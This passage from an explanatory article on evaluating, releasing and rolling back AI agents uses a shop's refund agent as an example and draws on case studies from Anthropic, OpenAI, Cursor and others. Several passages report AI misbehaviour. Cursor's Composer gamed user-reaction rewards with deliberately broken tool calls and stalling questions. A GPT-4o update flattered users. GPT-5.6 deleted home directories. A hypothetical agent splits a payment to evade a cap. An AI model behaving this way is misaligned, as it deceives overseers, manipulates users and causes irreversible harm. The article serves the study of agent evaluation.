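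Chawla and Koul compared the two approaches on their six incidents, which also include a wrong-sized trade and the deletion of a file in live use. For each incident, the cut-point test failed the original code and passed both the repaired code and a harmless edit. The test that fixed every output failed all three versions. Since they wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, the results show that the method works as designed but not how often it would catch faults elsewhere.

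They then introduced 192 small errors into the repaired tools, such as changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". The cut-point tests caught 51 and the fixed-output tests caught none. Of the 141 errors the cut-point tests missed, 31 affected only details the tests deliberately ignored. The other 110 made no difference on the recorded input. For example, if someone raised the shop's cap from $500 to $1,000, the tool would still refuse to pay $4,127, so the test would pass, but a mistaken $800 refund could now get through. The builders need more cases on both sides of the cap to catch that.

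Replays are fast enough to run on every change. All six took 3.6 milliseconds, and recording added about 23 microseconds per step. A recording may contain customers' personal data, so Chronicle removes sensitive values before it saves anything. A tool that runs live during a replay can still have real effects, so the builders should connect that tool to a test account.

A replay can't show what the agent would do once events differ from the recording. In the original run, the payment went through and the model told the customer that $4,127 was on its way. In the replay, the tool rejects the payment, so that reply no longer fits. The builders can call the real model at this point, but its response will vary from run to run. It might correct the amount to $40, hand the case to staff, or send nine smaller payments that each stay under the cap. Only new trials can show how often it does each.

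If the new run reaches a fixed step a different number of times than the recorded run did, Chronicle stops with an error, but it doesn't detect when the same steps happen in a different order. Chawla and Koul used a simulated model in all six incidents, even for the steps that ran live, so their results don't show how a real model reacts to a refused payment.

### Choosing the daily tasks

Someone still has to choose the 50 tasks for the daily run. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compares ways to choose a subset of tasks for testing an agent at Meta, which answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's main benchmark has 519 questions written by analysts, and a program grades each answer as pass or fail. A full run takes about three hours.

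They had results from 574 runs over 52 days. They used the first 287 to set up each method and the later 287 to test it, by estimating each run's full score from only some of its questions. The methods choose those questions as follows:

- **Random selection** draws a new set each time.
- **Caching** skips questions whose results have hardly varied over the past week, and reuses their usual result.
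- **A fixed subset** covers the whole range of difficulty. To choose 200 questions, the researchers sorted all 519 from easy to hard, divided them into 200 roughly equal groups and took the middle question of each.
- **Adaptive testing** chooses each question after seeing the results so far. It estimates the agent's ability, then picks the question whose result is hardest to predict, and finally estimates the results of the questions it never asked.

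The simpler kind of adaptive testing represents the agent's ability by a single number. It picks the question with the largest *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's estimated chance of passing. This is the question with *p* closest to 50%. A more elaborate kind uses several numbers, because an agent may be good at some types of question and poor at others.

The table gives the average difference between the estimated score and the score on the full benchmark, in percentage points:

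| Method | About 100 questions | About 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | 7.36 | 4.62 |
| Random selection | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed subset | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |

Caching gave poor estimates of the score but ranked the runs about as well as the other methods did. It probably shifted most scores in the same direction, which would leave their order nearly unchanged.

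Adaptive testing with several abilities was the most accurate method, but the team deployed fixed subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. Its evaluation system runs questions in parallel, while an adaptive test must wait for each result before choosing the next question. With a fixed subset, developers know in advance what will run and can compare two versions question by question. An adaptive test may give the two versions different questions, which would lose much of the advantage of paired comparison.

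Fixed subsets also need little preparation. She and Lin chose 200 questions using only the 14 runs from the last day of the setup period and got an average error of 1.41 points, almost the same as with all four weeks. The agent was changing little at the time, which may explain why one day was enough. On five other families of agents, the same subset had an error of 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random selection. She and Lin still advise choosing the questions again after a major change to the agent, and running the full benchmark from time to time to check the estimates.

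The study covers one company and one benchmark, and it didn't measure how many regressions each method would miss. A method can estimate the overall score well and still hide a loss in one group of tasks. Caching is the clearest case because it assumes the agent will still pass any question it has always passed, which is what a regression test is supposed to check. Adaptive testing also tends to leave out questions the agent almost always passes, and a fixed subset can't reveal a loss that affects only questions outside it.

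Suppose the shop chose its 50 daily tasks by difficulty alone and five of them happened to be gift cases. If the success rate on gifts fell from 80% to 45%, the daily run would have about two more failures than usual, which the builders could easily mistake for chance. They should choose tasks from each kind of request as well as each level of difficulty, and include extra tasks that test for the failures they most want to avoid.

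### Looking first where behavior has changed

The builders might find a regression sooner if they started with the tasks that a particular change affects, instead of running the same fixed subset every time. CASPER, the program by Muse and colleagues, is meant to identify those tasks. It runs a few tasks from every slice on the new version and checks for signs of change, rather than guessing from the edited instructions which tasks they will affect.

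The program first forms the slices from the old version's transcripts. It also identifies which patterns of work tend to go with success, such as how much of its effort the agent spends on testing and how often those tests fail. After a change, it runs one to four typical tasks from each slice. A classifier trained on earlier changes uses the results to predict whether each slice has got worse, got better or stayed the same. Developers see a list with the slices that have probably got worse at the top, starting with the largest changes in behavior.

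Muse and colleagues tested CASPER on four changes to a simple coding agent, using the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. Both changes to the instructions came from the agent's own developers. The last two columns give the improvement over checking slices in random order, based on how quickly the slices that had got worse turned up:

| Change | Faults solved | Slices that got worse | Improvement, one task per slice | Improvement, four tasks per slice |
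|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% to 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 8% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% to 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 14% | 46% |
| New rules for submitting a repair | 56.4% to 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 34% | 43% |
| Tool calls instead of commands written as text | 37.8% to 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 27% | 44% |

The last change raised the success rate by almost 25 points, and a fifth of the slices still got worse.

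These results probably overstate the program's performance. Muse and colleagues tried 12 configurations and reported the best one for each change. With three tasks per slice, the worst configuration found regressions after the switch to Opus more slowly than random order did. The researchers also counted a slice as worse if its failure rate rose at all, even though some slices had only five tasks. If the old version had passed every task in a slice, one chance failure in the new run counted as a regression, so some of the regressions CASPER had to find may have been noise.

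The savings are also limited. Running four tasks in each of 52 slices uses 208 of the 500 tasks before anyone investigates a slice. The classifier also needs results from earlier changes, which a new team won't have. The shop has only four kinds of request, so it would do better to run a few tasks of each kind and read the transcripts. CASPER might help a team that has thousands of tasks and can't run them all before each release.

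### Keeping the suite useful

A suite loses value unless somebody maintains it. When the agent fails a real customer, the builders should turn the case into a task. They copy the relevant records, remove personal details and write down the correct outcome. Then they run the task several times on the version that failed. If that version passes every time, they have probably left out whatever caused the failure, such as an earlier message from the customer. They should also add a task that calls for the opposite behavior. After the leak about the sister's parcel, for example, they should add a task in which the caller really did receive a gift.

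Anthropic suggests prioritizing the failures that affect users most. It found maintenance worked best when a dedicated team looked after the shared testing software, while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks and ran the tests. It also encourages salespeople and customer service managers to contribute tasks. At the shop, one builder could be responsible for the suite and the refunds staff could supply cases.

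As the agent improves, it may pass nearly every task, at which point the suite is saturated. Tasks the agent almost always passes reveal less about small differences in ability. This can be measured by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's pass rate on a task, which is 0.25 for a task it passes half the time and about 0.01 for one it passes 99% of the time. Anthropic warns that large improvements can then look small, because only the hardest tasks are left to pass. The builders then need harder tasks to measure progress, but the easy ones still belong in the regression suite.

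A suite can also become misleading when builders revise an agent against it many times. Mullen and Gunderman describe a loop in which a model rewrites its own instructions until a failing test passes, while the other tests check for new failures. The loop saves work, but it can produce instructions that suit those particular tests and don't help with other tasks. For example, if the failing task is about a scarf from an aunt, the model might add a line about scarves to its instructions.

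Even without such a line, choosing the version with the highest score exaggerates the agent's quality. Suppose the builders try 20 rewordings that make no real difference, run each once on the 200 tasks and keep the best. With the run-to-run variation assumed earlier, the winner will score about three points above its true level on average. A second run on the same tasks would expose this luck but not the problem with the line about scarves, because the agent would keep passing the task that line was written for and fail only when a customer received something else, such as a toaster.

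To detect that, the builders need to hold back some tasks, perhaps 100, with the same mix of requests as the main suite. Someone who doesn't write the instructions could run them before each release and show the builders the scores but not the transcripts. If the new version gains eight points on the main suite but only one on the held-back tasks, most of the gain probably won't reach customers.

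The held-back tasks also become less useful as a test the more they are used. If the builders keep revising the agent until a version passes them, they are tuning it to those tasks too, even if they never read a transcript. Eventually they will need to read a transcript to find out why a version failed. That task should then move to the main suite, and the refunds staff can replace it with a recent case, which also keeps the held-back set close to what customers are asking now.

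## Measuring the agent in live use

Suppose version 14 of the refund agent, which has the stricter lookup tool, passes the full comparison. It finds gift orders and no longer reveals someone's purchases to their sister. The builders know how it handles their 200 tasks, but not how it handles a customer who pastes in three order numbers or sends a photo of the wrong kettle. They can learn that only from real requests, so they have to decide how many customers will deal with the new version before anyone knows how well it works.

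### Shadow runs and canary releases

In a shadow run, both versions receive the customer's messages, but only the current one replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the ways to evaluate a live agent, and Zhou recommends it for high-risk uses because a company can check the new version's outputs before anyone acts on them. The builders must connect version 14's payment tool to a test account, or it will send a real $80 to the customer with the cracked lid.

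A shadow run can't show how a whole conversation would go, because the customer replies to the version she can see. If version 12 asks for a photograph and version 14 would have asked who bought the gift, her photograph doesn't answer version 14's question. The builders can only give version 14 the real conversation so far and look at its next step. This can reveal a crash, a wrong tool call or a jump in cost, but it can't show whether customers understand version 14's questions.

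A canary release gives the new version to a small share of customers before the rest. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending it 5% to 10% of traffic, watching for 24 to 48 hours, and returning to the old version immediately if satisfaction or other measures fall. That could mean thousands of conversations at a large company, but only 17 to 67 at the shop, which has 10,000 cases a month.

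Sending the new version 5% of traffic for two days would give the shop only 33 cases, enough to notice a payment tool that rejects every request but not much else. A version that pays wrong refunds 8% of the time would make about three such errors in 33 cases, and one with a 2% error rate would still make at least one about half the time. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), which deals with models whose data change over time, treats the length of the trial and the loss that triggers a return to the old version as choices to test rather than fix by convention.

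According to that paper, live traffic also shifts while the comparison is running, so the builders should compare version 14 with version 12 over the same hours. The system for improving customer-service agents described in *CARE* (2026) does this by sending part of the traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one.

### Randomized comparisons

If the shop tries version 14 only on customers who write in the morning, it can't separate the effect of the version from the effect of the time of day. A randomized comparison, or A/B test, avoids this problem by assigning versions at random. The shop should assign a version to each customer rather than to each conversation, because if a customer has dealt with both versions, either could be the reason they write again.

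*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports an eight-day test of this kind, in which a new customer-support agent and an older scripted bot each received 45% of eligible traffic. The new agent handled 80.8% of conversations without staff, compared with 63.3% for the bot. That alone could mean it was making staff harder to reach, but fewer of its customers wrote again:

| Customers who wrote again within | Old bot | New agent | Difference |
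|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% | 3.7 points |
| 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% | 5.2 points |
| Five days | 42.7% | 39.8% | 2.9 points |

If the company had stopped counting after 48 hours, the benefit would have looked almost twice as large as it did after five days, possibly because some customers took longer to come back.

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a live test that was too small to settle whether a new assistant helped more users solve their problems themselves. The assistant went to 5% of users, with 1,346 in the new group and 1,328 in the old one. Offers to connect the user to a person clearly fell, from 9.56% of responses to 2.49%, which matched an earlier replay of recorded conversations. But actual handovers hardly changed, at 8.56% and 8.20%, so counting offers as handovers would have suggested savings that didn't exist. The share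 of users who solved their problem themselves rose by 5.1 points, but the interval ran from a loss of 2 to a gain of 12. When more users got the new version, the gain was smaller.

To detect a rise in wrong refunds from 2% to 3%, the shop would need about 3,800 cases per version, which would take 23 days to collect with its traffic split evenly. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes the same limit at larger companies, where each live test uses traffic, takes several days and competes with other changes for a slot. The shop can run about one full comparison a month, so it should reserve these tests for changes that could cost or save a significant amount of money.

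| Method | What it can reveal | Who may be harmed | Time at this shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Crashes, wrong next steps, cost | Nobody, if all tools are disconnected | Days |
| Canary release | Large faults in real conversations | The 5% to 10% who get the new version | Days to a week |
| Randomized comparison | Smaller differences, and that the version caused them | Up to half of customers | Several weeks |
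| Rollback | Whether the problem disappears with the old version | Everyone served before it | Minutes to a day |

A rollback, which returns customers to the old version, is quick only if the builders have kept that version complete. Google Cloud's *Traffic splitting (A/B testing)* describes how a company can save unchangeable snapshots of an agent and assign each a percentage of conversations, so that rolling back only requires changing the percentages. A rollback does not reverse refunds that version 14 has already paid, and version 12 may misread notes that version 14 left in a customer's record. If the problem continues after the rollback, the builders should look for a cause that both versions share.

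### What customers' reactions leave out

In live use, teams rely on signs that something went right or wrong. Complaints are the most obvious sign, but their number depends on more than the agent:

complaints = cases × share that go wrong × share of those customers who complain

With 10,000 cases, a 2% error rate and one affected customer in ten complaining, the shop receives 20 complaints a month. If it adds a "report a problem" button and twice as many of them complain, it receives 40, although the agent is no worse. The other common signals can mislead in both directions too:

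| Signal | Too favorable when | Too unfavorable when |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Customers are overpaid, or give up | Complaining becomes easier, or a news story prompts people to write |
| Repeat contacts | A wrongly refused customer shops elsewhere | A satisfied customer writes about another order |
| Reversed actions, such as refusals that staff overturn | Staff review few cases | Staff start to review more |
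| Ratings | The agent pays people what they aren't owed | Customers resent a correct refusal |

A company can also raise its agent's ratings by giving the agent easier work. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, report that at Nubank, a digital bank, satisfaction with the agent usually rises if it passes hard cases and frustrated customers straight to staff. Nubank therefore tracks satisfaction alongside the share of requests settled without staff. In its trial of an agent for card deliveries, satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points and the share settled without staff rose by 29, so handing over the hard cases can't explain the improvement. *CARE* also monitors handovers but doesn't count every one as a failure, since a handover is sometimes right.

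Software companies can observe what users do with the agent's work. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, measures how much of the agent's code is still in the user's project after fixed intervals. A language model also reads the user's next message to judge whether the agent succeeded. If the user moves on to the next feature, it probably did, and if she pastes in an error report, it didn't.

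Cursor also used such reactions to train its own model, Composer, which learned to exploit them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and corrected the scoring. A refund agent tuned to avoid complaints might similarly ask for another photograph whenever it should refuse a refund.

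The shop can correct for most of these biases by having staff review a random sample of closed cases, whether or not the customer reacted. At $5 per case, 100 reviews a week cost $500. They would reveal overpayments and refusals that nobody complained about. After a month, the shop could estimate a 2% error rate to within about 1.3 percentage points.

Tool failures are easier to monitor because the harness can record them automatically. Heule and Katz divide them into unknown errors, which Cursor always treats as bugs, and expected errors, such as an attempt to read a file that doesn't exist. An alert goes off when the rate of unknown errors exceeds a fixed limit. Cursor compares the rate of expected errors with the normal rate for that tool and model, because models differ in how often they make such mistakes.

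### One change measured offline and live

Companies seldom publish both kinds of result for the same change. Cursor did so in November 2025, after it gave its agent semantic search, a tool that finds code by meaning instead of by matching text. Heule, Jia and Jain, in *Improving agent with semantic search*, first compared agents with and without the tool on a set of questions about codebases with known answers. They then ran an A/B test in which both groups of users had the same model:

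| Test | Result with semantic search |
|---|---|
| Offline: accuracy in answering questions | 12.5% higher on average; 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model |
| Live: agent's code kept by users | 0.3% higher |
| Live: code kept, in projects with at least 1,000 files | 2.6% higher |

Without the tool, users also sent 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-up requests.

All these results favor the tool, but the live gains are much smaller. Heule and colleagues explain that the live test covered every request, including many that needed no search, while the offline questions were all about finding things. The two tests also measured different things, since an agent can find the right file and still write code that the user deletes. Cursor gives no confidence intervals or user counts, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the 0.3% gain is.

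The same thing could happen to the shop's repair for gift orders. Gift orders make up 10% of the shop's test suite, so raising their success rate from 45% to 83% adds 3.8 points to the suite's average. If only 2% of real customers write about gifts, the live average will rise by less than 0.8 points. The repair helps each of those customers just as much, but the builders shouldn't promise the finance department a gain of nearly four points.

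Other evidence suggests that good offline tests can at least predict which version will do better in live use. Gupta and colleagues found a strong correlation between Nubank's offline scores and its live results. Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, reports that Cursor's own test suite matches developers' experience of the models more closely than public benchmarks do. Both companies were describing systems they had built and were pleased with, so other teams may find a weaker connection. Jain adds that live tests still catch cases where the agent's work looks correct to a grader but feels worse to the developer using it. Cursor therefore checks whether several live measures move together.

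A live test can also show that a plausible change isn't worth making. Heule and Katz tried a more expensive model for summarizing long conversations, but it made a negligible difference to quality, so they dropped it.

### A large fault in a small share of requests

A live average can hide a serious fault that affects few requests. Anthropic's account of its three infrastructure bugs in 2025 describes one that initially sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, starting on August 5. On August 29, a routine change to how the company distributed requests made the problem worse, and the share peaked at 16% two days later.

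Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose success fell from 80% to 40% on the affected requests and stayed at 80% on the rest. The fall in the average is the affected share times the loss:

0.8% × 40 points = 0.32 points

The average would fall from 80% to 79.68%. A team would need almost 250,000 trials before the fault and as many after it to detect that drop reliably. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, the average would fall by 6.4 points, and about 680 trials before and 680 after would be enough. If the team could compare the misrouted requests with the others, it would need only about 20 of each, because the two groups differ by the full 40 points.

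This is a good reason to record the circumstances of every request, such as the harness version, the type of case, the customer's language and the tool that responded. The shop can then look for groups of requests that the agent handles badly, though it has to allow for false alarms when it compares many groups. It can't group requests by the provider's server because it doesn't know which one answered.

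The harm was also concentrated among some users, because once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected far more often and others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted one another even though each could have been accurate.

Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26, before Anthropic had found the first. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other came from a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a chip, and sometimes made the system discard the most probable next token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The three bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the decline looked random.

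Anthropic's pre-release checks, which included benchmarks, spot checks and small canary groups, didn't stop the bugs. The company concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations" and had no clear way to link complaints to particular changes. Its privacy rules, which limit when engineers may read users' conversations, also made faults harder to reproduce. It has since built evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run them continuously on the servers customers use. A simple automatic test was enough to detect the stray characters.

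### Three changes to Claude Code

The faults of spring 2026 were in the harness, which Anthropic could edit and test itself. Anthropic's account lists three changes:

| Change | Withdrawn or fixed | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|
| March 4: default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | April 7 | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| March 26: old reasoning deleted when a user resumes an idle session | April 10 | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, but only in resumed sessions |
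| April 16: instruction to keep text short | April 20 | The evaluations used before release showed no loss |

For the March 4 change, Anthropic's tests did show that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. At high effort, the model had sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company made medium effort the default, but misjudged whether users would prefer greater intelligence or shorter waits. It told them about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most kept the new default. A team watching only the settings could have taken that for approval, but users' complaints suggested otherwise.

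The March 26 change was meant to make resuming old sessions cheaper, but a bug made the agent lose track of why it had chosen its earlier steps as it kept working. The deletions also kept the system from reusing stored text, which probably explains users' separate complaints about reaching their usage limits too soon. The bug got through several human and automated code reviews, tests of single functions and of the whole program, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated internal experiment also made it hard to reproduce. Even after the investigation began, engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause.

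Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its own review tool. With Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, the tool found the bug, but with Opus 4.6 it didn't. This was a retrospective test on one known bug, so it gives little evidence of how many bugs the tool would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

The evaluations Anthropic had chosen for the April 16 instruction were too narrow to show the 3% drop, which appeared only in the broader suite it ran after users complained.

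Two of the three changes were in effect from March 26 to April 7, and none were from April 10 to April 16. Each affected different users, so from the outside they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had begun looking into reports in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

Anthropic will have more staff use the public build and will run a broad evaluation suite for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Engineers will also restrict changes meant for one model to that model, and new tools make prompt changes easier to review. Any change that might make the agent less intelligent will go through a waiting period and a gradual release. A gradual release should help most with a change like the one on March 4, because Anthropic could compare complaints from users who have the change with complaints from those who don't.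 It would have exposed the March 26 bug only if someone had looked separately at resumed sessions.

### When users liked the worse version

OpenAI had the opposite problem in April 2025, when the live results for an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, were too good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. GPT-4o is a chatbot model, not an agent paying refunds, but any team can face the same conflict between measures.

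Before release, most offline evaluations looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' vague objection and released the model.

OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, the model was clearly misbehaving, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

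The A/B test was unlikely to expose this fault because OpenAI judged it by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that it had added to the model's training signals. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the test. The testers' opinion was less precise, but it didn't depend on those ratings.

The testers' unease about this update proved justified, but OpenAI doesn't mention in its account how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they objected to every other release, their objection to this one carried little information. OpenAI still decided to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and comment on them.

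Suppose version 14's average rating rises from 4.1 to 4.5 while the refunds staff say it "gives in too easily". The builders could look for a behaviour that would explain both, such as refunding late returns, which would please customers and worry staff. Reading thirty transcripts of late returns should be enough to show whether this happens often.

### How far to trust users' reports

Users were right that something had gone wrong in both of Anthropic's incidents, and the company says specific, reproducible reports helped it find the faults. User reports can also reveal rare harm that an average would not show. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted people's files. According to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the model was most often trying to set up a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by mistake,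 usually when it had full access to the computer and no protective barriers.

A company that dismisses such reports can lose its customers' trust as well as the information in the reports. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, writes that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users had canceled their subscriptions by the time Anthropic published its findings. Anthropic disputes that it lacked transparency.

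Users are less reliable about causes and amounts. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The symptoms match the faults Anthropic later confirmed. But Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied to a detailed analysis of this kind that an earlier update had stopped saving the model's reasoning in users' files. Anyone who measured reasoning from those files could wrongly conclude that the model was reasoning less.

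Estimates of the damage also varied widely. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's 3% figure concerns only the April 16 instruction. The two figures measure different things and can't be reconciled without knowing how Kennedy's team got its number.

Sometimes an investigation finds small faults rather than a single large one. After complaints about Codex in autumn 2025, OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to investigate for a week. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that they moved all staff to the setup customers use, removed more than 60 internal switches and examined over 100 reports a day. They also upgraded the feedback command so they could trace a report to the exact hardware involved. They found slightly worse results on some older machines, and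 a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

They also found that users were connecting more tools to Codex, and that more sessions ran so long that the harness had to replace the conversation with a summary. Tests confirmed that each summary made the results worse. So a user could be right that her results had declined even if nobody had changed the agent.

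In January 2026, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user known as johnzfitch, traced a fault to code that runs before the main program starts, which OpenAI had first shipped on October 1, 2025. The investigation at the end of October had evaluated every version from 0.40 onward, including 0.43, the first affected version, without identifying the fault. The user reported a cause, steps to reproduce the fault and measurements, and says it was fixed the next day.

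The shop should treat reports as reasons to investigate, not as estimates of how often things go wrong. It can automatically attach the agent's version, the transcript and the tool records to each report. If several reports are similar, the builders should check a random sample of that kind of case, including cases where nobody complained.

### Who can stop a release

The builders should write the rules for stopping before version 14 reaches its first customer, because afterwards they will have an interest in its success. Suppose they plan a week in shadow, a week at 5% of traffic, and then an even split until the full comparison is complete. They agree on these responses:

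| What happens | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reveals one customer's details to another | Roll back at once; staff take all such questions | Any builder or member of the refunds staff |
| Six wrong refunds in the week at 5% | Roll back | The builder on duty |
| Another guardrail measure exceeds its limit | Roll back | The builder on duty |
| A tester or staff member objects and points to transcripts | No further expansion until someone has checked similar cases | The head of refunds |
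| Ratings fall or repeat contacts rise, with errors within limits | No further expansion; investigate | The head of refunds |
| The full comparison meets the agreed margins and nobody's objection is open | Release to everyone | The head of refunds and the finance department |

High ratings and lower costs never cancel a response higher in the table. Without this rule, the shop could repeat OpenAI's decision and give satisfied customers more weight than the people who had noticed the problem.

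The limit of six wrong refunds is based on the number of cases checked. In a week, 5% of traffic is about 117 cases, so staff can check them all for about $585. If version 14 pays wrong refunds in 2% of cases, it has about a 3% chance of reaching six and triggering a needless rollback. If its true rate is 8%, it will reach six about nine times in ten. A version with a 4% rate would stay below six about two times in three, so the shop still needs the larger comparison, with its non-inferiority margin.

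A single confirmed leak is enough to trigger a rollback because the shop has already decided not to trade privacy for savings. The old version may have the same weakness, so staff should also handle those questions until the builders know the cause.

The rules make a release easier to stop than to resume because holding back a good version costs much less than releasing a bad one. If version 14 would save 20 cents per case, holding it back for a week would cost the shop about $470. If it instead pays wrong refunds in 8% of cases, compared with 2% for the old version, a week of full release would cost $8,400. An employee who stops a good version by mistake does little harm, and the shop should make clear that nobody will blame her for it.

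An objection with no transcripts to support it shouldn't block a release forever. The head of refunds could give the objector three working days to find examples, with a builder's help. If they find none, the release can continue, and the objection stays in the record in case customers later describe the same problem.

The builders should also practice the rollback during the shadow week, when no customer depends on version 14. They might discover that the old instructions no longer work with the new lookup tool, or that the only person with permission to switch versions is on vacation.

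## Whether an agent that cannot be measured can be safely improved

Evaluation costs the refund agent's builders money at every stage: $1,000 for a full comparison, weeks of split traffic and hours of staff time for reviews. The usual justification is that nobody can safely improve an agent that nobody can measure. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can tell what a change will do to an agent by reading the change.
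2. Improving an agent safely means keeping the changes that help and rejecting those that harm, with a limit on the risk of getting it wrong.
3. That takes a signal of each change's true effect that is larger than the noise.
4. Without measurement there is no such signal.

Each step holds for most changes to an agent and fails for some, and the exceptions determine how the claim has to be worded.

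### Judging a change by reading it

The line about gift orders in version 13 looked harmless, but it caused harm only in combination with another line about short replies. Developers of real harnesses misjudge their changes too. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that, among the 35 Qwen Code releases, those with many fixes tended to use more tokens without solving more faults.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) includes three "skills", pages of advice that a language model wrote for a coding agent and that the harness adds to the agent's instructions. All three open with the same six general rules and warn against the same two mistakes: renaming something that the task names exactly, and guessing how to prepare text for another model. Two of them raised the agent's average success on 11 technical tasks by 11.4 percentage points. With the third, the agent succeeded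 in every attempt at one of those tasks but gained little across all 11. The researchers picked these three from 100, so luck has probably exaggerated the differences, but a reader would have little chance of guessing which skill had which effect.

In principle, a proof could replace measurement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this idea to the Gödel machine of 2003, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would increase its expected utility. No practical version existed before language-model agents. The coding agent in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) also rewrites itself, but its developers replaced the proof with a test of whether the new version performs better.

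### What a team gains from imperfect judgment

A simple model shows how much depends on judging changes correctly. Each proposed change raises or lowers the agent's success rate by *d*, with equal chance. The team judges it correctly with probability *q*, keeps what it thinks is helpful and discards the rest. It therefore keeps a share *q* of the helpful half and 1 − *q* of the harmful half, and the expected gain per proposal is:

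½*qd* − ½(1 − *q*)*d* = (*q* − ½)*d*

A team that guesses has a *q* of 0.5 and an expected gain of zero, but its agent still changes. If *d* is one point, each proposal has a 1 in 4 chance of adding a point, a 1 in 4 chance of removing one, and a 1 in 2 chance of changing nothing. After 100 proposals, the standard deviation of the total change is √(100 × ½), or about 7 points. Roughly one such team in six ends up more than 7 points below where it started, another one in six ends up more than 7 points above, and neither can tell which happened.

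Proposals may also be more likely to hurt than help. If a share *h* of them help, the expected gain is *hqd* − (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*)*d*, which is positive only when *q* is greater than 1 − *h*. If 30% of proposals help, a team that guesses loses 0.2 points per proposal on average, and it has to be right more than 70% of the time to gain anything.

The shop can work out its own *q*. Suppose it keeps every version that scores higher than the last, each change is worth one point either way, and scores vary between runs as assumed earlier:

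| Test of each proposal | Correct decisions | Gain after 100 proposals, 50% helpful | Gain after 100 proposals, 30% helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% | 0 points | −20 points |
| 50 tasks, once each | 58% | +8 points | −12 points |
| 200 tasks, once each | 67% | +17 points | −3 points |
| 200 tasks, five times each | 83% | +33 points | +13 points |

The third step of the argument is therefore too strong. A one-point change is much smaller than the noise in a single run of 200 tasks, yet the shop still gains on average if half of its proposals help. A weak signal is useful, but it doesn't make the process safe. With 50 tasks, 42% of the changes the shop keeps are harmful, and it has about a one in nine chance of being worse off after 100 proposals. A team also doesn't usually know what share of its proposals help, and that share determines whether the same test produces a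 gain or a loss.

A stricter rule helps when most proposals are bad. If the shop adopts only versions that score more than three points higher on the 200 tasks, it keeps only about 20% of the helpful changes, but just 4% of the harmful ones. When 30% of proposals are helpful, this rule turns a loss of 3 points per 100 proposals into a gain of about 3.

Real changes differ in size and affect one another, so these figures are only a guide. But ZayxShawn observed a decline of this kind in the experiment where there was no large improvement to find. Keeping every edit that scored higher lowered the weakest agent's accuracy by 4.9 points, while the stricter rule left it unchanged.

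### Good proposals that the tests could not identify

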